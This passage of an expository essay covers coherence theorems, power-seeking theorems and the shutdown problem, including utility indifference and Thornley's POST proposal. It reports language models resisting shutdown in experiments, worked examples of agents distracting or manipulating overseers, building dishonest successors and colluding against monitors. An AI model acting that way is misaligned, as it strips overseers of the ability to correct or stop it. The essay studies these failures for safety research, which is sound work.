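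The second answer was that better theorems exist. Yudkowsky admits his own examples are only intuitive arguments, and says the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he doesn't know how to simplify. Roughly, the theorem is that any decision rule that doesn't maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities does worse than a rule that does.

For example, taking the umbrella is worth 5 to the walker in any weather, while leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 if it stays dry. Suppose she has a third option, wearing a thin coat, which is worth 2 in rain and 6 if it stays dry. No probability of rain makes the coat her best choice. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, she averages 2.5 in rain and 7.5 in dry weather, which beats the coat in both.

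This does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but Thornley answers that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. In the example, the numbers 5, 0, 10, 2 and 6 are already given, and the theorem only adds probabilities. It therefore can't show that an agent must have a utility function, or what the function's inputs should be.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and then considers variations that might be true. Thornley's point seems right as a correction to what people had written, but how much it matters depends on the domain of the utility function. Maria's choices fit no utility function over jobs and salaries, because whether she accepts the worse Leeds job depends on what she held before. They do fit a utility function over histories that assigns low utility to any history in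 which she gives up a job and later takes a worse version of it. If the domain is all histories, every agent maximizes some utility function, so the claim is trivially true.

### Why some pumps fail on updateless agents

An updateless agent can escape a pump that exploits a change of mind. Yudkowsky's example uses the Allais paradox, which involves two pairs of gambles:

- **1A:** $1 million for certain.
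- **1B:** a 90% chance of $5 million.
- **2A:** a 50% chance of $1 million.
- **2B:** a 45% chance of $5 million.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and 2B to 2A. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1, and $5 million have utility u. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9u, so u must be less than 10/9. The second requires 0.45u > 0.5, so u must be more than 10/9. No utility function over money allows both preferences.

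To exploit this, Yudkowsky sets a switch to A and says that he will toss a coin. The player gets nothing on heads, and gets 1A or 1B on tails, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the choice is between 2A and 2B, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. After the coin lands tails, the choice is between 1A and 1B, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

The second payment happens only because the player re-evaluates the gambles after seeing the coin. An updateless player with the same tastes compares three policies before the toss. Leaving the switch alone gives 2A, moving it once gives 2B for a cent, and moving it twice gives 2A for two cents. This player chooses to move the switch once and sticks to that policy after tails, just as an updateless agent pays Omega after the coin has landed. The player therefore pays one cent for the preferred gamble and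 wastes no money.

In a forum discussion of the independence axiom, one commenter explained that an updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so it has no second decision that could contradict the first. Dai has said that UDT came partly from asking what happens if one drops the axiom. His type signature allows preferences that violate the axiom over sums of money, because it assigns utilities to combinations of histories. The value of winning $1 million in one possible world can therefore depend on what happens in the others. An updateless agent with such preferences maximizes expected utility over combinations of histories, but not over sums of money.

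One of Byrnes's critics, who generally defends Yudkowsky's essay, accepts that a money pump for updateless agents would need additional assumptions about self-modification. So if advanced AI will follow the updateless form of LDT, some of the standard arguments for expected utility don't apply to it as they stand.

### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can give a language model thousands of choices and check whether its answers are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, showed them to models in pairs, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome.

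Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle like the diner's. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

Critics doubt that such answers reflect stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), found that models' answers to survey questions about values changed with the format of the question. Thornley's argument brings out another problem with the format. A model that must reply "A" or "B" can't say that it is unable to compare the options, so its preferences will appear complete whether or not they are.

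The study can't establish whether the models' preferences are about end states, histories or events. Low rates of cycling are compatible with all three. The options were sentences about things that might be true, so they are closest to Jeffrey's propositions. A sentence such as "ten people recover from a fatal illness" leaves open what happened earlier and how the world ends up. A model might also choose a sentence for what it suggests about the rest of the world, as an agent who follows EDT would.

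*Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests using consistency to train models as well as to test them. If a model's behaviour satisfies the axioms of a suitable theorem, some well-defined objective rationalizes it. Developers could therefore train a model to violate the axioms less often by checking only its own responses, without specifying an objective. This would make the model coherent, but the method doesn't determine which objective the model would end up with. Developers would also have to decide which options count as the same, and so how much of a history the model's preferences may depend on.

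Other researchers have asked models about decision theory itself. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes questions whose answers all decision theorists would accept, which test whether a model understands the problem, and questions about what to do in cases where the theories disagree. Models varied widely, but those that understood the problems better tended to favour EDT's answers over CDT's. These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

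Here the models compared acts, such as taking one box or two. EDT and LDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a preference for one box doesn't distinguish them, but a choice in XOR blackmail would. A preference for one box also doesn't reveal the domain of the agent's preferences, because an agent who wants only to be rich tomorrow and one who cares about the whole of history can both take one box for the money.

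A more informative question would hold the end state fixed. Researchers could describe two plans that end with the same resources, the same people in charge and the same memories, but only the first would let people keep control throughout. If a model reliably chose the first, even when it had to give something up to do so, its answers would not fit a utility function over end states. Those answers might still not predict what the model does when it carries out its own plan, so researchers would also need to give it the same choice in a task.

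## Which kinds of preference lead to power-seeking

Even if we can't tell what an AI's preferences are about, we might still predict some of its behaviour, because some means are useful for almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. How strong this tendency is depends on what the agent's utility function is defined over.

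### The standard argument

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers because someone asked it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine would seek control only because more computers would make a proof more likely and people might switch it off before it finished. An AI that wanted to cure a disease or make paperclips would have similar reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally in 2012 that some means raise the chance of achieving many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

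Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the claim about power as, roughly, that power helps many different agents achieve their goals, so they will pursue it. It is hard to deny that power helps. Joseph Carlsmith, quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), considers it useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". It is less clear that agents will therefore pursue it, since gaining power takes time and an agent may also care about how it achieves its goals.

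### Turner's theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the argument, partly because critics suspected that it projected human drives onto machines. The paper uses the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The world has a finite set of states, S. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function R : S → ℝ gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

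There are infinitely many reward functions, so saying that "most" of them favour an action requires a definition. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and rearrange which state gets which reward. Suppose that going left leads to one final state, going right gives the agent a choice of two others, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0. These rewards can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Going left is best in the two where the left state gets the 10, and going right is best in the other four. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second.

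The main theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited time. Such an agent's long-run outcome might be to stay in one state or to cycle through several. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping states around turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes. Then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set.

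An agent usually cannot leave the shutdown state, so shutdown offers only one long-run outcome, while staying on often offers many. In such cases, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, letting a ghost catch the player leads to a single "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes open. An optimal player therefore tends to stay alive even when the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

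Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best long-run reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states to settle in, the power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4.

However, gaining power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, one route leaves three long-run outcomes open and another leaves only two of those three, but the first route takes longer to reach the two they share. The second route, which gives less power, is optimal with probability 2/3.

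*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory beyond Markov decision processes and optimal policies. It covers any agent whose choices depend on the expected utilities of outcomes. That would include an LDT agent, as long as we count the outcomes that go with each output of its decision function.

### Counting options in each domain

Turner later wrote several forum posts on how the result changes with the domain of the utility function. In a small example, an agent can either switch off and remain off for two steps, or stay on and be in any of three states, A, B or C, at each step. We draw its utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each possible input to the utility function is then equally likely to have the highest utility.

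| What utility depends on | Inputs available if it switches off | Inputs available if it stays on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The last state** | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| **The sequence of states** | 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9/10 |
| **The sequence of states and the agent's action labels** | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 | 1/2 |

In the bottom row, the agent's program issues one of three labels at each step: "go to A", "go to B" or "go to C". While the agent is on, the label determines the state, so there are still nine sequences. After it switches off, the program keeps issuing labels, although they have no effect, so the single history of two steps in the "off" state becomes nine histories. An agent with such preferences usually has one favourite sequence, so it isn't indifferent to being on, but that sequence is as likely to begin with switching off as with staying on.

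This result depends on the labels continuing after switch-off. If they stopped, there would be one history with the agent off and nine with it on, and the chance would be 9/10 again. A real machine issues no commands while it is off, so the bottom row fits some formal models better than it fits hardware.

The number of steps also matters if utility depends on the whole sequence of states. Over ten steps, an agent that stays on can follow 59,049 sequences, so a random utility function over sequences would favour switching off in only one of 59,050 cases. If utility depends only on the last state, the chance that staying on is best remains 3/4.

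Utilities that are sums of rewards for each state behave like utilities over the last state, even though they depend on the whole sequence. In the small example, the best sequence with the agent on stays in whichever of A, B and C has the highest reward. A mixed sequence such as A then B can never be the best, so the chance is 3/4 rather than 9/10.

In Turner's example, an agent flips pixels in a small image for fifty steps, and "dies" if it flips a certain pixel first. With four pixels, an agent that survives its first move can bring about more than 10²⁸ sequences of images, but there are at most 16 images it can end on. Turner concluded that instrumental convergence is moderate for rewards on states, extremely strong for utilities over everything the agent observes, and absent for utilities that also depend on the agent's actions. In the last case, optimal behaviour tends to look like random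 twitching, as in Shah's construction.

A commenter on Turner's work described a similar effect in chess. Someone had given a chess program arbitrary numbers instead of sensible evaluations of positions, then made it play against itself. Versions that looked further ahead consistently beat versions that looked less far ahead, and they tended to keep more legal moves available. A line of play with more available moves leads to more positions, so it is more likely to contain the position with the highest number. The account is second-hand, but it fits the counting argument well.

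### Two claims about preferences over histories

Byrnes says that instrumental convergence depends on preferences purely about future states, which suggests that preferences over histories weaken it. This seems to conflict with a claim by a commenter on his post about corrigibility, who cited Turner for the view that preferences over histories lead to even more power-seeking.

The commenter's claim is true of arbitrary preferences over sequences of states, for which the chance rises from 3/4 to 9/10. But Byrnes's broader sense of "histories" includes the agent's own actions, and the chance falls to 1/2 for arbitrary preferences over sequences that include action labels.

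Turner and Byrnes also asked different questions. Turner counted how many utility functions favour staying on, whereas Byrnes asked whether a designer could find one that doesn't lead to power-seeking. Even among random utilities over sequences of states, one in ten favours switching off, and a designer could deliberately choose one of those. A designer could also choose a preference for human control at every step, like the one that favoured plan A over plan B. A utility function over end states could not express that preference.

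A wider domain gives developers more harmless preferences to choose from, but it can also make an arbitrary preference more likely to favour power. Which effect matters more depends on how reliably developers can give an AI the preferences they intend.

The commenter also distinguished two reasons an agent might have little use for power. An agent that cares only about the near future doesn't care about most of what power would help it control. An agent that cares about its own actions, such as one that wants to twitch its arm, already controls what it cares about.

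### How much the counts predict

Random utilities are a poor model of how people build AI. Turner and colleagues point out that designers try to specify good reward functions, and that real policies are rarely optimal. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Most goals that people can describe also depend on a few features of the world rather than assigning a separate value to every state. Suppose the agent in the small example cares only about the colour of a lamp, which is green when the agent is off and red in A, B and C. The agent then has only two values to compare, so staying on is best with probability 1/2, even though it still leads to three states. If the lamp had a different colour in each state, the probability would be 3/4. We should count the differences that matter to the agent, and we need to know something about its goal to identify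 them.

One reader asked whether the results would survive if simple utility functions counted for more than complicated ones. Another argued that they would, then withdrew the argument as mistaken but still expected a weaker version to hold. In a note added in 2023, Turner called his post on the different domains correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. He wrote that rewards mainly determine how an AI's internal settings change during training, and are not the AI's goals.

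According to *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, most preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms favour power in the settings the theorems cover. Coherence is then some evidence about how an agent will behave, but only once we have specified what counts as an outcome. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the idea of instrumental convergence but concludes that it may be of limited use for prediction. The same seems true of the theorems. They make it unsafe to assume that an AI with a badly chosen goal would be harmless, but they don't show how likely a given training method is to produce such a goal.

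### Causal influence diagrams

If we do know what an agent cares about, we can ask more directly what it has reason to influence. The standard causal model for this is the causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses to analyse AI systems. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and nodes for other features of the situation. An arrow means a direct causal influence, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

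One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and aims for as many clicks as possible:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. To check whether the system could gain by changing opinions, Everitt and colleagues keep the usual posts and consider how many clicks those posts would get if different posts had shaped the user's opinions. Suppose a user clicks on 20% of ordinary posts, but would click on 50% of the same posts after polarizing material had changed their opinions. The increase of 30 percentage points comes entirely from the change in opinions.

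An agent has this kind of reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that an incentive to control something should apply only to what the agent can influence. The weather may affect how often people click, but the posts don't affect the weather, so the agent has no such reason to control it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that an agent can never gain from changing a variable that has no path to its utility.

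A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. If polarizing posts changed opinions without changing clicks, the system would gain nothing by showing them. We also cannot tell from the path alone which way the agent will try to change things. An AI that values human control at every step has reason to influence whether people are in control, but that may mean protecting their control.

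The arrows into the utility node also show the domain of the agent's preferences. If the agent cares only about the last state, a single arrow runs from that state to the utility node. If it cares about the whole sequence of states, an arrow runs from each one. If it cares about its own action labels, an arrow runs directly from the decision node. An agent with only this arrow from decision to utility, such as the twitching robot, has no reason to control anything besides its own actions.

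### Adding the decision function

In Newcomb's problem, a causal influence diagram has these paths:

choice → payoff

prediction → opaque box → payoff

The prediction affects the payoff, but no arrow runs from the choice to the prediction. An agent who reasons from this diagram would be glad if somebody changed the prediction in her favour, but she cannot change it herself.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds a node for the rule that produces the agent's decision. In the FDT agent's graph for this problem, arrows run from this node to both the choice and the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on the node, so the prediction lies on a path from what she sets to what she wants. The same test for incentives therefore gives a different answer, and an LDT agent can have reason to influence the prediction through what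 her decision function returns. The paper suggests analysing the incentives of different decision theories in this way, but leaves the full analysis to later work.

An LDT agent can have a reason to be predictable. In Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the predictor is right. An LDT agent who takes one box expects q × $1,000,000, which rises by $10,000 for each percentage point of accuracy. A CDT agent who takes both boxes expects (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which falls by $10,000 for each point. Before the prediction, the LDT agent therefore has reason to let the predictor inspect her code, while the CDT agent has reason to hide hers unless she can first bind herself to taking one box.

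It can also give her a reason to keep commitments. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the predictor fills the second box only on predicting that the agent would take it alone if she saw that it was full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since the money is already there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they receive an average of

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

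An FDT agent leaves the thousand when she sees the million, and takes the thousand when the second box is empty. She receives an average of

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

As with Parfit's hitchhiker, CDT and EDT agents would commit to this policy in advance if they could, while the FDT agent does not need to.

An agent that chooses a policy instead of an act can handle both versions of Newcomb's problem with ordinary causation. Ordinary causation is not enough for the twin prisoner's dilemma, because physically changing the output of one machine's code would not affect the other machine. FDT supposes that the output changes wherever the code runs, so the twin's choice also lies on a path from the decision function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a procedure for measuring the effects of such interventions, even in principle. They suggest that researchers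 analysing incentives could probably use a version of EDT that chooses policies without updating instead.

None of this removes the usual reasons to seek power. If an AI wants paperclips, the path

decision function → choice → steel → paperclips

is still there, whether or not anyone predicts what the AI will do. When someone does, LDT adds another consideration. If a steel supplier delivers only to machines that it predicts will pay afterwards, an LDT agent has reason to pay even after the steel has arrived, just as the hitchhiker pays in the city.

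Whether people gain from this reasoning depends on whose predictions matter and what the agent has reason to commit to. It could lead an AI to cooperate with its copies as well as to pay a supplier. Some AI safety proposals have several AI systems police one another, in the hope that each will expose the others' misbehaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems with a suitable decision theory might avoid exposing one another and collude against their overseers instead.

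## Shutdown, self-modification and successors

An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and following LDT doesn't remove that reason. Researchers have tried to design preferences that would remove it. Designing them is harder if the AI can rewrite its own program or build other AIs, because its preferences must then also lead it to preserve whatever makes it safe.

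### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent with a shutdown button. They start with two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain its designers' mistakes, while U_S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a function U that gives the agent five properties:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
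2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

In their model, the agent takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that tells it whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action a₂. The combined function has the signature

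U : A₁ × O × A₂ → ℝ

where A₁, O and A₂ are the sets of possible first actions, observations and second actions. Each triple is a complete history of this small world, as one of Byrnes's commenters pointed out. The early work therefore already used a wide domain, and its failures need some other explanation.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if someone does. Suppose that shutting down after a press is worth c, and that the agent has these options:

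| First action | Chance of a press | Utility if nobody presses | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work normally** | 40% | 10 | 6 + 0.4c |
| **Distract the programmers** | 10% | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| **Alarm the programmers** | 80% | 9 | 1.8 + 0.8c |

If c is below 7, the agent does best by distracting the programmers so that they don't press the button. If c is above 10.5, it does best by alarming them so that they press it. It works normally only if c is between 7 and 10.5. If interfering had no downside for the agent, c would have to be exactly 10. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects, so an agent that had just won a lottery might start to protect itself.

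### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it gains nothing by interfering.

Soares and colleagues adapt his method by adding a correction term, f(a₁), to the utility of being shut down:

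U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if someone presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not it observes a press. In the table, working normally becomes worth 10 and the other two actions 9, whatever c is, so the agent works normally. It still shuts down after a press, because f depends only on the first action and so adds the same amount to the utility of every second action.

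Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the AI want to preserve the switch and its effects even if it can modify itself. The formula does not achieve this. Suppose the agent is writing software for some cranes, and making the cranes obey shutdown commands would reduce U_N by a tiny amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not make them obey, however bad it is under U_S for the cranes to keep moving after the switch is pressed, because the correction term offsets the whole loss if the cranes make shutdown worse.

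The agent may also try to manage the news. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average of U_N given no press is 10. On tails the agent receives the same 10 as compensation for the press, so it builds the arm. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

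Soares and colleagues compare this to the behaviour critics attribute to EDT, and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might prevent it. For example, the compensation could be what the agent would have received from the same toss if nothing had pressed the button. After tails, this compensation is 0, so building the arm is worth 5, no more than watching. They think the crane problem is harder to solve, because compensating the agent for being shut down is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids that problem but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it accepts bad gambles.

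Designers must also decide what U_S should reward. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped its machinery at once, but it might have to stay on for days to dismantle everything safely.

### Byrnes's corrigible paperclip maker

Byrnes's 2021 post offers a different approach, in which an AI scores possible plans on how well each fits two concepts, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then carries out the plan with the best combined score. It learns the concepts much as people do, for example by reading books or watching videos.

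The control score gives this AI a reason to make the cranes obey shutdown commands, since cranes that nobody can stop would leave people with less control. A plan to remove the AI's own corrigibility or build an uncontrollable successor would also score badly. Byrnes acknowledges that the score doesn't prevent the AI from doing such things by accident.

Whether it would leave people free to press the button depends on how it combines the scores. Suppose the AI will make 100 paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone shuts it down. If it leaves people alone, there is a 30% chance that they press the button. If it charms them, the chance falls to 5%, but its control score falls from 1 to 0.9. With a weight of w on control, the two plans are worth:

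- **Leave people alone:** 0.7 × 100 + w = 70 + w
- **Charm them:** 0.95 × 100 + 0.9w = 95 + 0.9w

It leaves people alone only if w is greater than 250. If its concept of control does not count charm as a loss of control, no weight is large enough.

Language models already face a version of this conflict between finishing a task and letting people stop them. Thorstad (2026) discusses an experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading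 models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence about catastrophes because it involved one task in which no model could do serious harm.

Those models date from 2025. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into records of coding tasks and sessions with real developers. They also gave the models a tool for checking whether a request was authorized. Some models confirmed that the request was authorized and still did not comply, saying they were prioritizing unfinished work. This is what we would expect if a model put more weight on the task than on obedience, although its stated reason may not be the real one.

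Soares and colleagues had already argued against relying on penalties for manipulation, because an agent that benefits from deceiving its programmers will look for methods that the definition of "deception" misses. They think running such a search is dangerous even if we expect it to fail, and they compare the approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The same objection applies to Byrnes's control score if the AI still benefits from keeping people away from the button.

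One commenter made the related point that an AI trained with a device for recognizing corrigibility would learn to fool the device. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving the rainforest is in her own head, and she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. This is a good reply to the worry that the AI would deceive itself. But Byrnes adds that Sally's colleague Ahmed might understand "saving the rainforest" slightly differently, and in some strange situation might strongly oppose what she does. An AI's concept of human control could differ from ours in the same way. Byrnes suggests that the AI could rate plans lower if they stretch its concepts too far, or ask people about them, but he regards this as an open problem.

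The proposal also hasn't been stated mathematically yet. The commenter who advised Byrnes to study LDT argued that any way of weighing the two aims can be written as a utility function over histories. Until Byrnes writes one down, he can imagine a different weighting for each case and mistakenly conclude that the proposal works. The commenter added that switching between two utility functions depending on the situation would not help, because while the AI is using the first, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never switches to the second.

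In 2021 Byrnes knew of no argument that ruled out his approach. He thought such an AI could still do original research, since people care about more than the distant future and yet have invented rocket engines. He was more sceptical in 2025. He agreed that he hadn't written down a utility function and might get stuck if he tried. He described a preference for people's continuous power as a toy example rather than a good plan for an AI's motivation, and said he had no solution to the alignment problem.

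### Which preferences an agent passes on

A critic in the 2025 discussion of *Foom and doom 2* argued that an AI's preferences about its own acts may not last. An AI that objects to committing murder itself will not necessarily build a successor with the same objection, but an AI that wants more people to live will want its successor to want that too.

Suppose an AI is choosing a successor to run a shop. An honest successor would make 5 sales, and a dishonest one would make 8 by telling 3 lies. The AI gives each sale 1 point and subtracts 10 points for each lie that it cares about.

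| Which lies the AI cares about | Honest successor | Dishonest successor |
|---|---|---|
| **Only its own** | 5 | 8 |
| **Anyone's** | 5 | 8 − 30 = −22 |

An AI with the indexical preference "that I do not lie" builds the dishonest successor, and one that wants fewer lies in the world builds the honest one. The same reasoning applies to self-modification if the AI does not count its rewritten self as "I".

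The critic compared such preferences to a person's disgust at picking up insects, which she might give up if the disgust got in the way of her other goals. Another participant objected that disgust is only an impulse, whereas the preferences we would want in an AI are more like integrity, honesty and loyalty. The critic replied that some people endorse their disgust and would not remove it.

The other participant then imagined developers asking an AI that values integrity to build a successor that is honest and unwilling to disempower people. The developers also ask the AI to warn them if it would not really try. An AI with real integrity would either do the job properly or admit that it wouldn't. This participant also found it bizarre that anyone would keep a principle when rewriting herself but not pass it on to a successor, since a future self is a kind of successor.

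The critic agreed that the AI in this example would pass its preferences on, but attributed this to the instructions and the AI's wish to follow them. The critic thought nobody knows how to give an AI such a wish that lasts as the AI becomes more capable. The other participant expected the right kind of integrity to be fairly stable, and thought tests could detect a bad version unless the AI was scheming.

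The two examples differ in whether the preference covers what the agent builds. Byrnes points out that someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot did the killing. If the AI in the shop wants "that neither I nor anything I build lies", the dishonest successor scores −22 again. An agent can therefore pass on an indexical preference, but only if it takes responsibility for its successors. Byrnes was unsure whether this notion of responsibility would leave loopholes.

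A preference that the world continuously keep some property, such as people staying in control, does not need this addition, because it already covers whatever a successor does. The critic agreed that such preferences work well with self-modification and successors. So a preference can be reflectively stable, meaning an agent would keep it if it could rewrite itself, without being purely about future states.

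A preference about the world does not always give an AI a reason to preserve that preference in its later self. Suppose that at each moment an AI cares only about how many lamps are lit in the next five seconds. Its preference doesn't mention the AI, but the AI has no reason now to make its later self care about later lamps. It would have such a reason only if its earlier and later versions cared about the same things. A successor also doesn't always need to share its maker's preference. Someone who wants a warm house can install a thermostat, which does not want anything in the ordinary sense.

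### Thornley's preferences over trajectories

Thornley proposes an approach that works even if an AI places no value on human control. His 2024 theorem describes the problem this approach has to avoid. As Thorstad presents it, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to prevent a press, and an agent that expects to do better after a press will try to cause one. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. It therefore does not apply to an AI that dislikes tampering for its own sake. Thorstad notes that some natural responses to the problem reject this assumption.

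Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, worries that training may fail to give an AI a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. Manipulating a user to avoid being switched off counts, for example, but pleasing the user does not. He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

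- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that have the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories that have different lengths.

A trajectory here is the sequence of states and actions until someone shuts the agent down. To have no preference between two options means, in Thornley's usage, to choose between them at random. The agent's preferences are incomplete, like Maria's over jobs in Leeds and Lisbon, but no improvement, however large, would make it prefer a trajectory of a different length. Instead of one utility function over all trajectories, it has a separate function for each length n:

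uₙ : Hₙ → ℝ

where Hₙ is the set of trajectories of length n.

In practice, an agent can rarely choose how long it will run. It can only make some lengths more likely. Thornley's argument that it won't resist shutdown has these steps:

1. The agent has no preference between prospects that share no possible lengths. This follows from POST and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet.
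2. A competent agent does not pay to make one outcome more likely than another if it has no preference between them. Someone who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream she gets from a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
3. The agent therefore never pays to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown almost always costs some time or energy that the agent could have used for its goals, so it allows the shutdown.

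The last step also assumes that an agent with several options never chooses one when it prefers another.

In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that likes paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
| **Resist** | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

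An ordinary paperclip maximizer resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average instead of 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options within each column and allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip in both columns.

Sometimes one option is better if the AI is shut down early and another is better if it runs longer. Thornley adds conditions that settle these cases, and proves that the agent then maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. If the utilities for different lengths are on the same scale, the agent adds up an option's utilities across the lengths. Suppose an AI can put $1 in its user's account now, or put in nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first plan scores 1 with early shutdown and 1 without, for a total of 2. The second scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3. The AI therefore chooses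 the second plan, as the user would want if an early shutdown were unlikely.

### Training and criticisms

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley would give them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, while keeping them from observing or remembering their earlier choices. In a simplified version, the agent gets a reward of 1 when its choice differs from the previous one and 0.5 when it repeats it. With two lengths available, an agent that always picks the same one averages 0.5, while an agent that picks at random with equal chances averages 0.75, because it repeats itself only half the time. Thornley reports that the method worked well when he and his co-authors tried it on some simple reinforcement learning agents. That is encouraging but limited evidence about AI systems that understand their situation and can plan around their training.

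Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem come with a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI systems perform worse. The investment example shows how this could happen with Thornley's solution. Because the AI ignores how likely each length is, it still invests when early shutdown is 99% likely, which gives the user an average of 3 cents instead of $1. Designers can choose how much weight the AI gives to its results at each length, but the AI can't adjust those weights to the probabilities in a particular case.

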